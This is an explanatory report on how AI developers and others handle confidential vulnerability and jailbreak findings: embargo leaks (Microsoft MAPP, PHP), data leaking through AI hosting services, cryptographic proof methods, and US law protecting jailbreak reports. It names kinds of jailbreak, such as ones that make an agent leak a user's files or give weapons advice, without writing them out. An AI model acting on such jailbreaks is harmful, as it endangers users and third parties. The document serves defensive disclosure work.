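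In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Cyber Security News reports that the company had leaked sample attack code for a Windows flaw. In March 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was investigating whether another partner had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server. Microsoft had sent sample code to partners on 23 February, and similar tools appeared in attacks that began around 28 February, two days before Microsoft released a patch.

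The suspicion returned in July 2025, when hackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro as saying that MAPP members were notified of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis showed Chinese hackers exploiting the flaws as early as 7 July, a day before the patch. Eye Security, another security company, counted more than 400 compromised systems.

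Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the exploits. The timing fits, because the attackers knew about the flaws before a patch existed that could have revealed them. But it doesn't prove there was a leak, since a researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in May, and other people might have found the flaws independently. Microsoft's first patch also failed to stop the attackers, so some of the later damage would have happened even if no partner had leaked anything.

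Microsoft changed the programme without publicly establishing who was to blame. *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that Microsoft limited access for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments. According to Windows Central, these companies, about a dozen of them in China, now get a general written description at the same time as the patch and no sample code.

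This was a sensible response to uncertain evidence. A dozen companies under the same legal duty do not pose independent risks, since one rule could make all of them pass on the same report. Microsoft also reduced what it sent the companies rather than excluding them, so they can still protect their customers, though later. The restriction doesn't address leaks through a dishonest employee or a hacked computer at a partner elsewhere. Developer A's practice of sending a working example only when a description is not enough would limit what every recipient gets.

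### How the PHP embargo broke

PHP's recipients had agreed to wait until Thursday 22 October 2026. The secret was in trouble well before then:

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16th | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming, and Chainguard finds the flaw |
| 17th | Chainguard receives the full details; someone attempts to exploit the flaw |
| 20th, about 15:00 UTC | The official reference numbers of the two flaws circulate online |
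| 21st, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes repaired versions |
| 21st, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes, a day early |

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks on 20 October, so no single person was responsible. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News soon came down, but screenshots of it had already spread. A picture of Calif's attack tool and a short video of an attack also leaked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, while noting that everyone was supposed to wait. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who spread the news had not known there were any restrictions. This is a good reason to insist on named readers, since people can't be bound by terms they have never seen.

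Chainguard's decision was deliberate. Lorenc said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much of the information was already public, and that his own staff had found the flaw with little effort. He thought the disclosure rules allowed early release once attacks had begun. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only people probing for the flaw, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Lorenc said he notified the group immediately.

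Other evidence is inconclusive. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. The PHP Foundation said that it knew of no functional exploit when it released them. Both can be true, because an attempt may fail. The timing is still troubling because the first attempt came three days before the public leak, so either someone had already disclosed the flaw or an outsider had found it.

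Barnes argued that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could survive, because someone is always probing. He is right about that, but he gave too little weight to Lorenc's point about how easily his own staff found the flaw. Once the software's name was public, attackers with a good AI model could find it too. Still, Chainguard would have done better to press the whole group to release sooner than to release alone, because its repaired versions gave attackers a fix to study more than six hours before many distributors had theirs ready. The group could have avoided some of the dispute by writing down in advance whether attempted attacks or only successful ones would end the embargo, and who would check the reports.

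Errors in the early news also did harm. The most widely repeated advice was to switch off one PHP setting, but Daubois explained that this helped with only the less serious of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he had read mentioned the best temporary protection. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October.

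Mass hacking did not follow. Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted it, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The leak's share of the disruption is hard to judge, since a flaw this serious would have caused a rush whenever it became public. But the outcome suggests that an embargo can be worthwhile even if it is broken, because by the time the news leaked, the fix existed and many recipients had had weeks to prepare.

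### Leaks from public bodies

Government bodies hold secrets for thousands of companies, which makes them attractive to thieves. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They copied test filings, some of which contained real unpublished results. In a January 2019 complaint, the SEC alleged that traders had used the files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. News that a severe flaw would delay a leading AI model could be worth as much to a trader. Because test filings can also be stolen, a developer trying out a government's reporting system should use invented data.

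In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their vaccine. Some of the material appeared online the following month. The agency said some of the leaked emails had been altered before publication in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. A developer whose report leaks may likewise have to show which parts are genuine. It can do this by keeping a digital fingerprint of every file it sends, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

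In the third case, an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool run by CISA, an agency that helps others avoid such breaches, between 23 and 26 January 2024. The tool held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The intruder got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti products. CISA found no evidence that the intruder took anything, but it could not rule out access and notified the companies in June. The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so CISA was still holding sensitive plans for a programme it could no longer enforce.

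Information can leak without an intruder. Politico reported in January 2026 that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He had special permission to use the service, which the Department of Homeland Security blocked for most other staff, and his uploads set off automated security warnings. CISA described his use as short-term and limited. The technical controls worked, but the exemption had gone to one of the people most likely to receive sensitive files.

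These incidents show which questions to ask any recipient, but they don't show that governments leak more often than companies. Public bodies often have to disclose a breach, and nobody knows how many similar cases companies have kept quiet.

### Checks to make before sending

| Check | What to ask for | What it would have addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Named readers | A list of people, and the sender's consent before anyone joins it | People spreading the PHP news without knowing of the embargo |
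| Access logs | A record of who opened each file and when, stored where an intruder cannot change it | Uncertainty about what the intruder saw at CISA |
| Retention limit | A deletion date for each part, with written confirmation | Chemical plants' files outliving the programme |
| Breach notice | A warning within a fixed number of hours, even if the recipient only suspects a breach | Five months between the CISA intrusion and the notices |
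| No outside AI services | A technical block, without exemptions for senior staff | The ChatGPT uploads |

A sender should match its demands to the material. Making all five would be excessive before telling a rival that a flaw exists, but reasonable before handing over a working example. Public records laws can require government bodies to keep documents, so they may be unable to promise deletion. In that case, the sender can leave out the most dangerous parts.

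The rule on AI services will be the hardest to enforce, because engineers increasingly use AI models to understand a flaw and write the fix. An engineer who pastes a report into an outside service shares it with that service, the company that hosts the model and any reseller between them, none of which has agreed to the embargo.

Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happens to such material, and its chief research officer described the results in Moore (2026), *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait, such as a unique web link or a password-like key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the bait, so any use meant that someone had read the prompt.

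*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host AI models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied requests from the hosts' real customers as well. Other prompts leaked through resellers, without a break-in.

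Many of the prompts were sent with a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to stop a service from keeping them. The setting could not stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrived, and some services ignored it. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed three of those hosts after the research and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 connections, some as a precaution. It also told the customers who might be affected.

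The study doesn't give a leak rate usable for *p*, because a few breached hosts accounted for much of the loss and other services may have leaked nothing. Dragos also sells security products, but the bait was objective evidence that somebody had read the prompts, and a developer can't know which host a recipient's engineer will use. Frontier developers can avoid the problem by running their own models on their own servers. A government agency would need an AI system inside its own secure network, or would have to do without one.

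The security firm IOActive (2026) has proposed that AI companies help enforce such a rule. Organisations would register hard-to-notice patterns in their source code, and AI companies would check for those patterns in the text customers paste in. The same method could cover vulnerability reports, and it would catch thieves as well as careless employees. However, it depends on AI companies taking part, and it would miss an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

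### Finding out who leaked

Dragos could tell which service had leaked because each secret went into one prompt to one provider and nowhere else (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). A developer can do the same with a vulnerability report by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, for example by changing a few words, the order of two paragraphs or the name of an attached file. The developer keeps a list of which version went to whom and checks it if any of the text appears online. The technical facts should be the same in every copy, since a changed number could make one recipient's fix fail.

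The 2012 MAPP leak shows that even accidental marks can help trace a leak. When attack code for the Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website, Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his own report. The code also contained what looked like a Microsoft case number. The public could therefore tell that the code had passed through Microsoft, but not which partner had leaked it. In the PHP case, everyone under the embargo had the same two reference numbers, so finding those numbers online did not help identify who had leaked them.

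Canary tokens work like Dragos's bait. The sender puts a link or a key in the report that only raises an alarm when someone uses it. This can reveal a theft that the recipient hasn't noticed, whereas a marked copy helps only after the leaked text has appeared elsewhere. Links cause false alarms because many email systems automatically open them to check for viruses, so a key to an empty account is more reliable. The sender should tell recipients that the report contains tokens, but not where, to deter misuse and prevent them from setting off an alarm by accident.

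Both methods miss some leaks. A person who reads about a jailbreak and describes it to a friend sets off no alarm, so the lack of an alarm doesn't show that a report is safe. Rewriting a text with an AI model can remove every mark in its wording, and two recipients who compare copies may spot the differences. A mark also shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. The three hosts that Dragos identified were victims of theft, and a sender who accuses a partner based on a mark alone may be blaming another victim.

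### What to do after a leak

The sender first needs to know how much has leaked. If only a rumour that a flaw exists has leaked, the sender may have days to act, though Chainguard's experience suggests that it could be as little as one night. If the working example has leaked, the sender should assume that attackers are already using it. The sender should also rate the flaw again because the technique is no longer secret.

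All recipients should hear about the leak at once and through the same channel, with a proposed new release time. Otherwise each will guess whether the embargo still holds, as happened with PHP. If the fix is ready, releasing it early will usually be right. If it isn't, the sender can publish a temporary protection without explaining the flaw. On 20 October, PHP's users needed an authoritative instruction, but the advice reaching them came from screenshots.

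An AI developer has more options than PHP's maintainers had, at least for a model on its own servers. It can tighten a filter within hours, even if this temporarily blocks some harmless requests, or limit the affected abilities to verified customers. It can also search its records for people who tried the leaked technique. Rivals with the same flaw need the warning just as quickly.

The sender can wait until users are safe before looking for the source of a leak. It should ask the suspected recipient for its access logs and give it a chance to look for a break-in. Expelling a company that was hacked and promptly said so would discourage other recipients from reporting their own breaches. If the recipient hid the leak or deliberately broke the terms, the sender can remove it, as Microsoft did with Hangzhou DPtech. If the evidence is unclear, the sender can give the recipient less detail and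 share it later, as Microsoft did in 2025.

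## Proving a finding without handing over the details

A developer can sometimes let a recipient check a finding, or protect itself against it, without sending the working example, which the recipient then cannot leak. The simplest ways of doing this need no special technology.

### Viewing, querying and sending the fix

Under supervised viewing, the recipient's staff visit the owner's premises, study the material on the owner's computers and take away only notes the owner has checked. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent example. Three researchers, on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. They used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board the agents had used. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI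 excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The recipient's staff see what the owner shows them, so supervised viewing is better for confirming a finding than for discovering what the owner left out.

It also protects bulky material better than short material. Nobody can memorise a model's weights or a thousand transcripts, but an engineer can easily remember a one-paragraph jailbreak.

With query access, the owner keeps the files and answers questions about them. A testing institute can send prompts to a model without receiving its weights, and a rival could send a developer a suspicious prompt and ask whether it matches a jailbreak the developer already knows. But the owner sees every question. A developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass, and a government tester's prompts may themselves be secret. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing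 and Lum (2026) write that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long protected outside tests of Google's models. Those protections depend on the developer keeping its word. The owner should also limit the number of questions, because someone who can ask as many as they like can gradually work out what the files contain.

Developer A could also send rivals a filter that blocks the jailbreak, or a detection rule that recognises it, and withhold the working example. A detection rule lets the recipient find past attacks in its records as well as stop new ones. But anyone who holds the filter can try prompts against it until they learn what it blocks. A could prevent that by running the filter on its own servers, but B would then have to send A its customers' prompts. B can't easily tell whether a filter built for A's model catches the variants that work on B's. Detection rules are safest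 when they describe something narrow, such as the accounts or internet addresses an attacker has used.

### Matching hashed lists

Suppose A and B each keep a list of internet addresses from which people have tried to jailbreak their models. They want to know which addresses appear on both lists, but neither wants to show the other its whole list.

A and B could compare hashes, the codes also used to check whether anyone has edited a file. Identical texts give identical codes, and nobody can work backwards from a code to the text. A hashes each address and sends the codes to B, which hashes its own addresses and looks for matches.

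B can't reverse a code, but it can guess possible entries and check whether their codes match. The older and still common internet address format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and an ordinary graphics card can hash all of them in under a minute. B would then know every such address on A's list. It can guess email addresses and phone numbers the same way. Mixing a secret key into the hashes keeps outsiders from guessing, but B can still guess because it needs the key to make its own codes.

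Hashing a jailbreak prompt is safer than hashing an address because long, unpredictable text is much harder to guess. However, changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and attackers constantly reword their prompts, so comparing hashes finds exact copies of a jailbreak but misses almost all variants.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find which entries their lists have in common without giving either party codes it could test guesses against. One version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. For example, (*x*³)⁷ and (*x*⁷)³ both equal *x*²¹.

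In this small example, A's three addresses hash to the numbers 12, 25 and 40, and B's two hash to 25 and 33. A picks 3 as its secret power, and B picks 7. After every calculation they divide by 101 and keep only the remainder.

1. A raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends the results to B.
2. B raises those results to the power 7 and returns them in the same order.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power 7 and sends them to A.
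4. A raises B's results to the power 3 and compares the two finished lists.

| List | Hashed address | After its owner's power | After the other company's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| A | 25 | 71 | **54** |
| A | 40 | 67 | 26 |
| B | 25 | 78 | **54** |
| B | 33 | 96 | 77 |

The number 54 is on both finished lists, so A knows that B also has the second address. A learns nothing about B's other address except that it exists. B learns only how many addresses A has, unless A announces the match. With numbers this small, either company could find the other's secret power by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent based on elliptic curves.

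A can no longer test guesses on its own computer, because it doesn't know B's power. But it can still cheat by adding guesses to its list, and if it entered every possible address, the matches would reveal B's entire list. B should therefore limit how many entries A may submit and how often. Like plain hashing, this version finds only exact matches, so it suits lists of accounts and addresses better than lists of jailbreaks.

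### Secure enclaves

A testing institute may want to try secret jailbreaks on a model whose weights are also secret. Normally either the institute reveals its prompts or the developer hands over the weights, and developers have strong reasons to keep their weights private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and noted growing concern about the national security risks of leaked weights.

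A secure enclave offers a way out. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever is being processed, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware also signs a statement of exactly which code is running, which outsiders can check before sending anything. This check is known as attestation. A test works roughly as follows:

1. Each side supplies a fake version of its material, such as a small public model or invented prompts.
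2. A researcher writes the test using the fakes.
3. Both sides read the code, agree who will receive the results and give their approval.
4. They check by attestation that the enclave is running the approved code.
5. Each side sends its real material in encrypted form, and the enclave runs the test.
6. The results go to the agreed recipient, and the enclave shuts down and erases the rest.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of this approach with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, ran it. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone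 on the same call. The transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real confidential material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, with unreleased prompts. Neither tester saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's answers.

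This time Google also wanted to hide parts of its code, and a tester can't normally approve code it can't read. MINT Research describes a plan in which Google would hide the sensitive parts, and a software check would confirm that those parts could call only approved functions, none of which could reach the network. The tester would then know that the hidden code couldn't send the tester's prompts out.

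The trial fell short of this design. Rebuilding the model entirely from approved components proved too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code uninspected. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the testers still had to trust Google to some extent, even though they were hiding the prompts from it. The 2024 pilot separated the parties better by using Microsoft's cloud, but it involved nothing secret. A convincing trial would use real secrets and a host that owns neither the model nor the tests.

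The computing slowdown is below 5%, according to measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA cited in the trial's technical report. Legal agreements and code review take much more time and effort. The trial also ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between processors in a cluster might reveal something about the model. The American testing institute and OpenMined are now doing further research together, which NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

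The same arrangement could show whether A's jailbreak works on B's model without B seeing the jailbreak or A seeing the weights. The two companies would have to agree on a program to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and the enclave would release only the result. If the result were "harmful", B would know that its model was vulnerable but not how to fix it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives an example. Someone runs a program that adds two secret numbers, then publishes the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

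To prove a software flaw, the finder uses the attack as the secret input to the proof. The program is public, and the finder proves that some input drives it into a state it should never reach, such as reading memory that belongs to something else. The finder does most of the computing, because the proof has to cover every step the program takes. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), checking the proof takes milliseconds even if the original computation took hours.

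Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool, described in *Cheesecloth*, that produces such proofs for real software. They used it to prove that older versions of two widely used programs each contained a flaw. One was Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. To keep the proofs practical, the tool discloses some information about which parts of the program ran, which could help an attacker narrow the search. Both flaws were already well known, so the work showed that the method is feasible but did not test it on a flaw that was still secret.

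Blockchains are a promising setting for this kind of proof because their programs often control money directly. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a researcher could prove that a sequence of transactions would drain a program's funds while publishing only the state of the blockchain before and after. The researcher could then claim a reward without first showing anyone how to steal the money.

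### Google's proof of a cheaper quantum attack

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a new result. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin in minutes with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. No such machine exists yet, but the estimate affects how soon people need to move to newer cryptography. Google had previously published its attack designs in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations. SecurityWeek says Google developed this approach in coordination with the US government.

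The proof concerned point addition, the most expensive step of the attack. Google wrote a public program that took a secret circuit and did four things:

1. It published a hash of the circuit, so that Google could not later swap in a different one.
2. It used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random test inputs, so that Google could not pick easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked the answers.
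4. It confirmed that the circuit stayed within stated limits, such as 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a costly type of quantum operation.

Google then proved that the program had finished without an error. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, of passing all 9,024 tests. The probability has to be this small because a cheat could keep altering a faulty circuit until it happened to generate test inputs that the circuit could handle.

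The proof covered only this one step, so readers had to use ordinary reasoning to estimate the gate count of the whole attack. The attack repeats point addition 28 times, each time with some table lookups, so the total is about 28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶), or 81 million Toffoli gates. This is within the 90 million that Google announced. The estimate of half a million physical qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof did not cover.

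Two weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security company, published a forged proof of a circuit that supposedly needed only 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Its researcher had found mistakes in Google's checking program. One allowed an invalid instruction to perform an operation without adding it to the count. Another let a circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum computer can't. The forgery passed Google's original verification code. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But anyone relying on a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the program that defines what it proves, and few of the officials or executives who receive one could inspect that program. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the code with good documentation.

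Others soon published designs comparable to the one Google withheld. About two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a full design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. More than a hundred people, working with AI agents, then competed in public to improve such circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry had less than half the product of qubits and Toffoli gates of Google's circuit. The contest's task was slightly easier than the real attack, because one of the two points to be added was an ordinary known value. A version adapted to the real attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, still fewer of each than Google's circuit.

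Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that his team had published a key technique four months earlier in a paper on a different algorithm, and that Schrottenloher had made the connection. He gives three other reasons to expect such secrets to fail: announcing a hidden solution attracts attention, makes the solution easier to find by revealing that it exists, and tells an enemy whom to coerce. He concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

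His first reason applies mainly to public announcements. A developer that sends a proof privately to one software company doesn't attract many competitors. The second applies to private proofs too, as Chainguard's overnight discovery of the PHP flaw suggests. A precise claim can be a better hint than a vague one. Google's paper included the general approach and the exact efficiency of the result, so readers knew what to aim for and when they had reached it. Nobody knows how long the rediscovery would have taken without the announcement, especially as the earlier paper was already public.

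### What a defender still needs

Google's proof was useful because the defence did not depend on how the attack worked. Defenders needed to replace elliptic-curve cryptography whatever the circuit looked like. The same may be true of some of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026.

For most vulnerabilities, a proof that the flaw exists doesn't show maintainers where to fix it. If OpenSSL's maintainers had received only a proof that Heartbleed existed, they would have known that some input exposed a server's memory, but they would have had to search a large program for the mistake. An attacker who saw the proof could have begun the same search. Trail of Bits argues that a proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, because users often need technical details to defend themselves after a patch comes out. It cites the common practice of publishing those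 details 30 days after the patch.

Zero-knowledge proofs are an even poorer fit for jailbreaks. The proof would need the model's weights, which the person who finds a jailbreak usually doesn't have. Even a developer testing its own model would have to prove the enormous number of calculations behind each answer, and would need an exact program for deciding which answers count as harmful. For now, an enclave or a supervised demonstration is a more realistic way to convince a sceptical recipient.

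An official deciding whether a threat is real may need only a demonstration, but the engineers who have to fix the flaw usually need to know how it works. A developer that first shares only a proof should therefore agree at the same time on when, and to whom, it will explain the flaw.

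## Legal confidentiality for material given to governments

Anything a developer sends to a US federal agency can become a government record, and almost anyone may request such records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A rival or a journalist could therefore request a jailbreak report. Three federal laws can keep the report private, but each covers different material and has its own conditions.

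### Business secrets under FOIA

Companies usually rely on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, many courts protected such information only if its release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each shop's yearly food-stamp sales. A trial judge ordered the release of the figures after finding that it could cause shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

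The court did not decide whether information still counts as confidential if officials give no assurance that they will keep it private. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* tells agencies to treat privately held information as confidential in that case, unless they had indicated that they would publish it. Judges need not follow the guide, so a developer should get the assurance in writing.

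A safety report also has to count as "commercial". According to the Department of Justice, the appeals court in Washington considered a non-profit institute's nuclear safety reports commercial because their release could affect the fortunes of the power companies that belonged to the institute. The Frontier Model Forum could make a similar argument. But in 2023 the same court held that commercial consequences are not enough unless the information itself is commercial in nature or function. A developer's description of its own filter probably qualifies. A jailbreak discovered by an unpaid academic might not, since another court refused to treat a noncommercial scientist's research design as commercial information.

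Exemption 4 lets an agency refuse a request but does not require it to. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture chose not to appeal after it lost, so a grocers' trade association appealed instead. A developer should therefore mark confidential passages and name a contact for the agency to notify if someone requests them. The Trade Secrets Act separately makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

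### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

A 2002 law created a stronger category called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). It covers non-public information about the security of systems such as power grids. For information to qualify, a company must submit it to CISA voluntarily, with a written statement that the company expects protection under the law. If the company gives the information orally, it must send the statement soon afterwards.

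Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials who knowingly leak it can be imprisoned for up to a year and lose their jobs. If a company submitted the information in good faith, regulators and private plaintiffs may not use the submission directly in a civil case without the company's consent, though they may still obtain the same facts from other sources.

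A flaw that AI discovers in power grid control software fits this category well, but a jailbreak of a general chatbot fits only if the developer can connect it to infrastructure security.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability. A defensive measure, such as a filter, detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability.

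The U.S. Code requires federal agencies to withhold this material from the public, whereas Exemption 4 only permits them to. Agencies may use it for cybersecurity, to prevent specific threats such as terrorism or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and trade secret theft. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but regulators may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules. If a developer reported a weak filter, a regulator could not use the report to punish lawful conduct, but could use it to develop a rule requiring better filters.

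The Act also blocks lawsuits over sharing information, but customers whose data a hacker stole could still sue over the flaw itself. Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. The U.S. Code excludes prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans from this exemption, and those plans would probably include release dates. Some people have proposed a separate antitrust exemption for AI safety.

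The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains how to qualify:

1. Extract only what is needed to describe the threat or the defence. A compromised computer's entire hard drive would probably not qualify, but indicators taken from it would.
2. Share it to protect an information system.
3. Remove personal information that the company knows is unrelated to the threat.
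4. Use a channel that carries protection from lawsuits.
5. Mark the material as commercial, financial and proprietary if officials should treat it that way.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because protection from lawsuits depends on how the material is shared. It covers material sent to CISA through its automated system, a web form or email. It also covers exchanges with a company's own federal regulator, and follow-up discussions with federal agencies about an indicator already shared through a protected channel. A developer that sends a jailbreak to CAISI first can receive the Act's other protections but not this one, even if CAISI forwards the report to CISA immediately. It is safer to send the report to CISA first and then brief CAISI.

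But CISA's system automatically passes reports to the Departments of Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Federal policies must also ensure that indicators sent by other routes reach these bodies as quickly as practicable. A developer therefore can't rely on the Act to keep a working example within one agency, and would reveal less by giving a supervised demonstration.

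### Whether a jailbreak qualifies

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Whether the Act covers a jailbreak depends mainly on whether the safeguard the jailbreak defeats is a "security control". The U.S. Code (2024) defines such a control as one that protects against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. A security vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

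| Finding | Does it qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that an AI model finds in ordinary software | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| A weakness in encryption that protects real systems | Yes | It could help defeat a security control |
| A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak its user's files | Very probably | It defeats a control protecting information |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to attack other people's networks | Arguably | The safeguard protects computers, but not the one it runs on |
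| A jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons | Probably not | The safeguard mainly protects people, not computers |
| A dangerous capability in a model that works as intended | Probably not | No security control has failed |

These are readings of the definitions, not court rulings. On the fourth row, the developer can point out that the definition refers to "an information system" without requiring that the system belong to the company using the control. An opponent could reply that the definition of "cybersecurity threat" excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and that coaxing a chatbot does only that. However, the law defines vulnerabilities separately, without that exclusion. The developer has the better argument when a jailbreak enables hacking, but if a court disagreed, the developer would already have shared the report without protection.

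Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, as saying he could make a good argument that the law's definitions cover much of what AI needs. He still wants Congress to add matters such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. Until Congress acts, a developer should report hacking jailbreaks separately from biological ones, so that doubts about the legal protection of one report do not affect the other.

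### A law that keeps expiring

On 5 December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a February law extended it to 30 September. That renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, which uses lawyers' nickname for the Act. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the latest extension, to 11 December, in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

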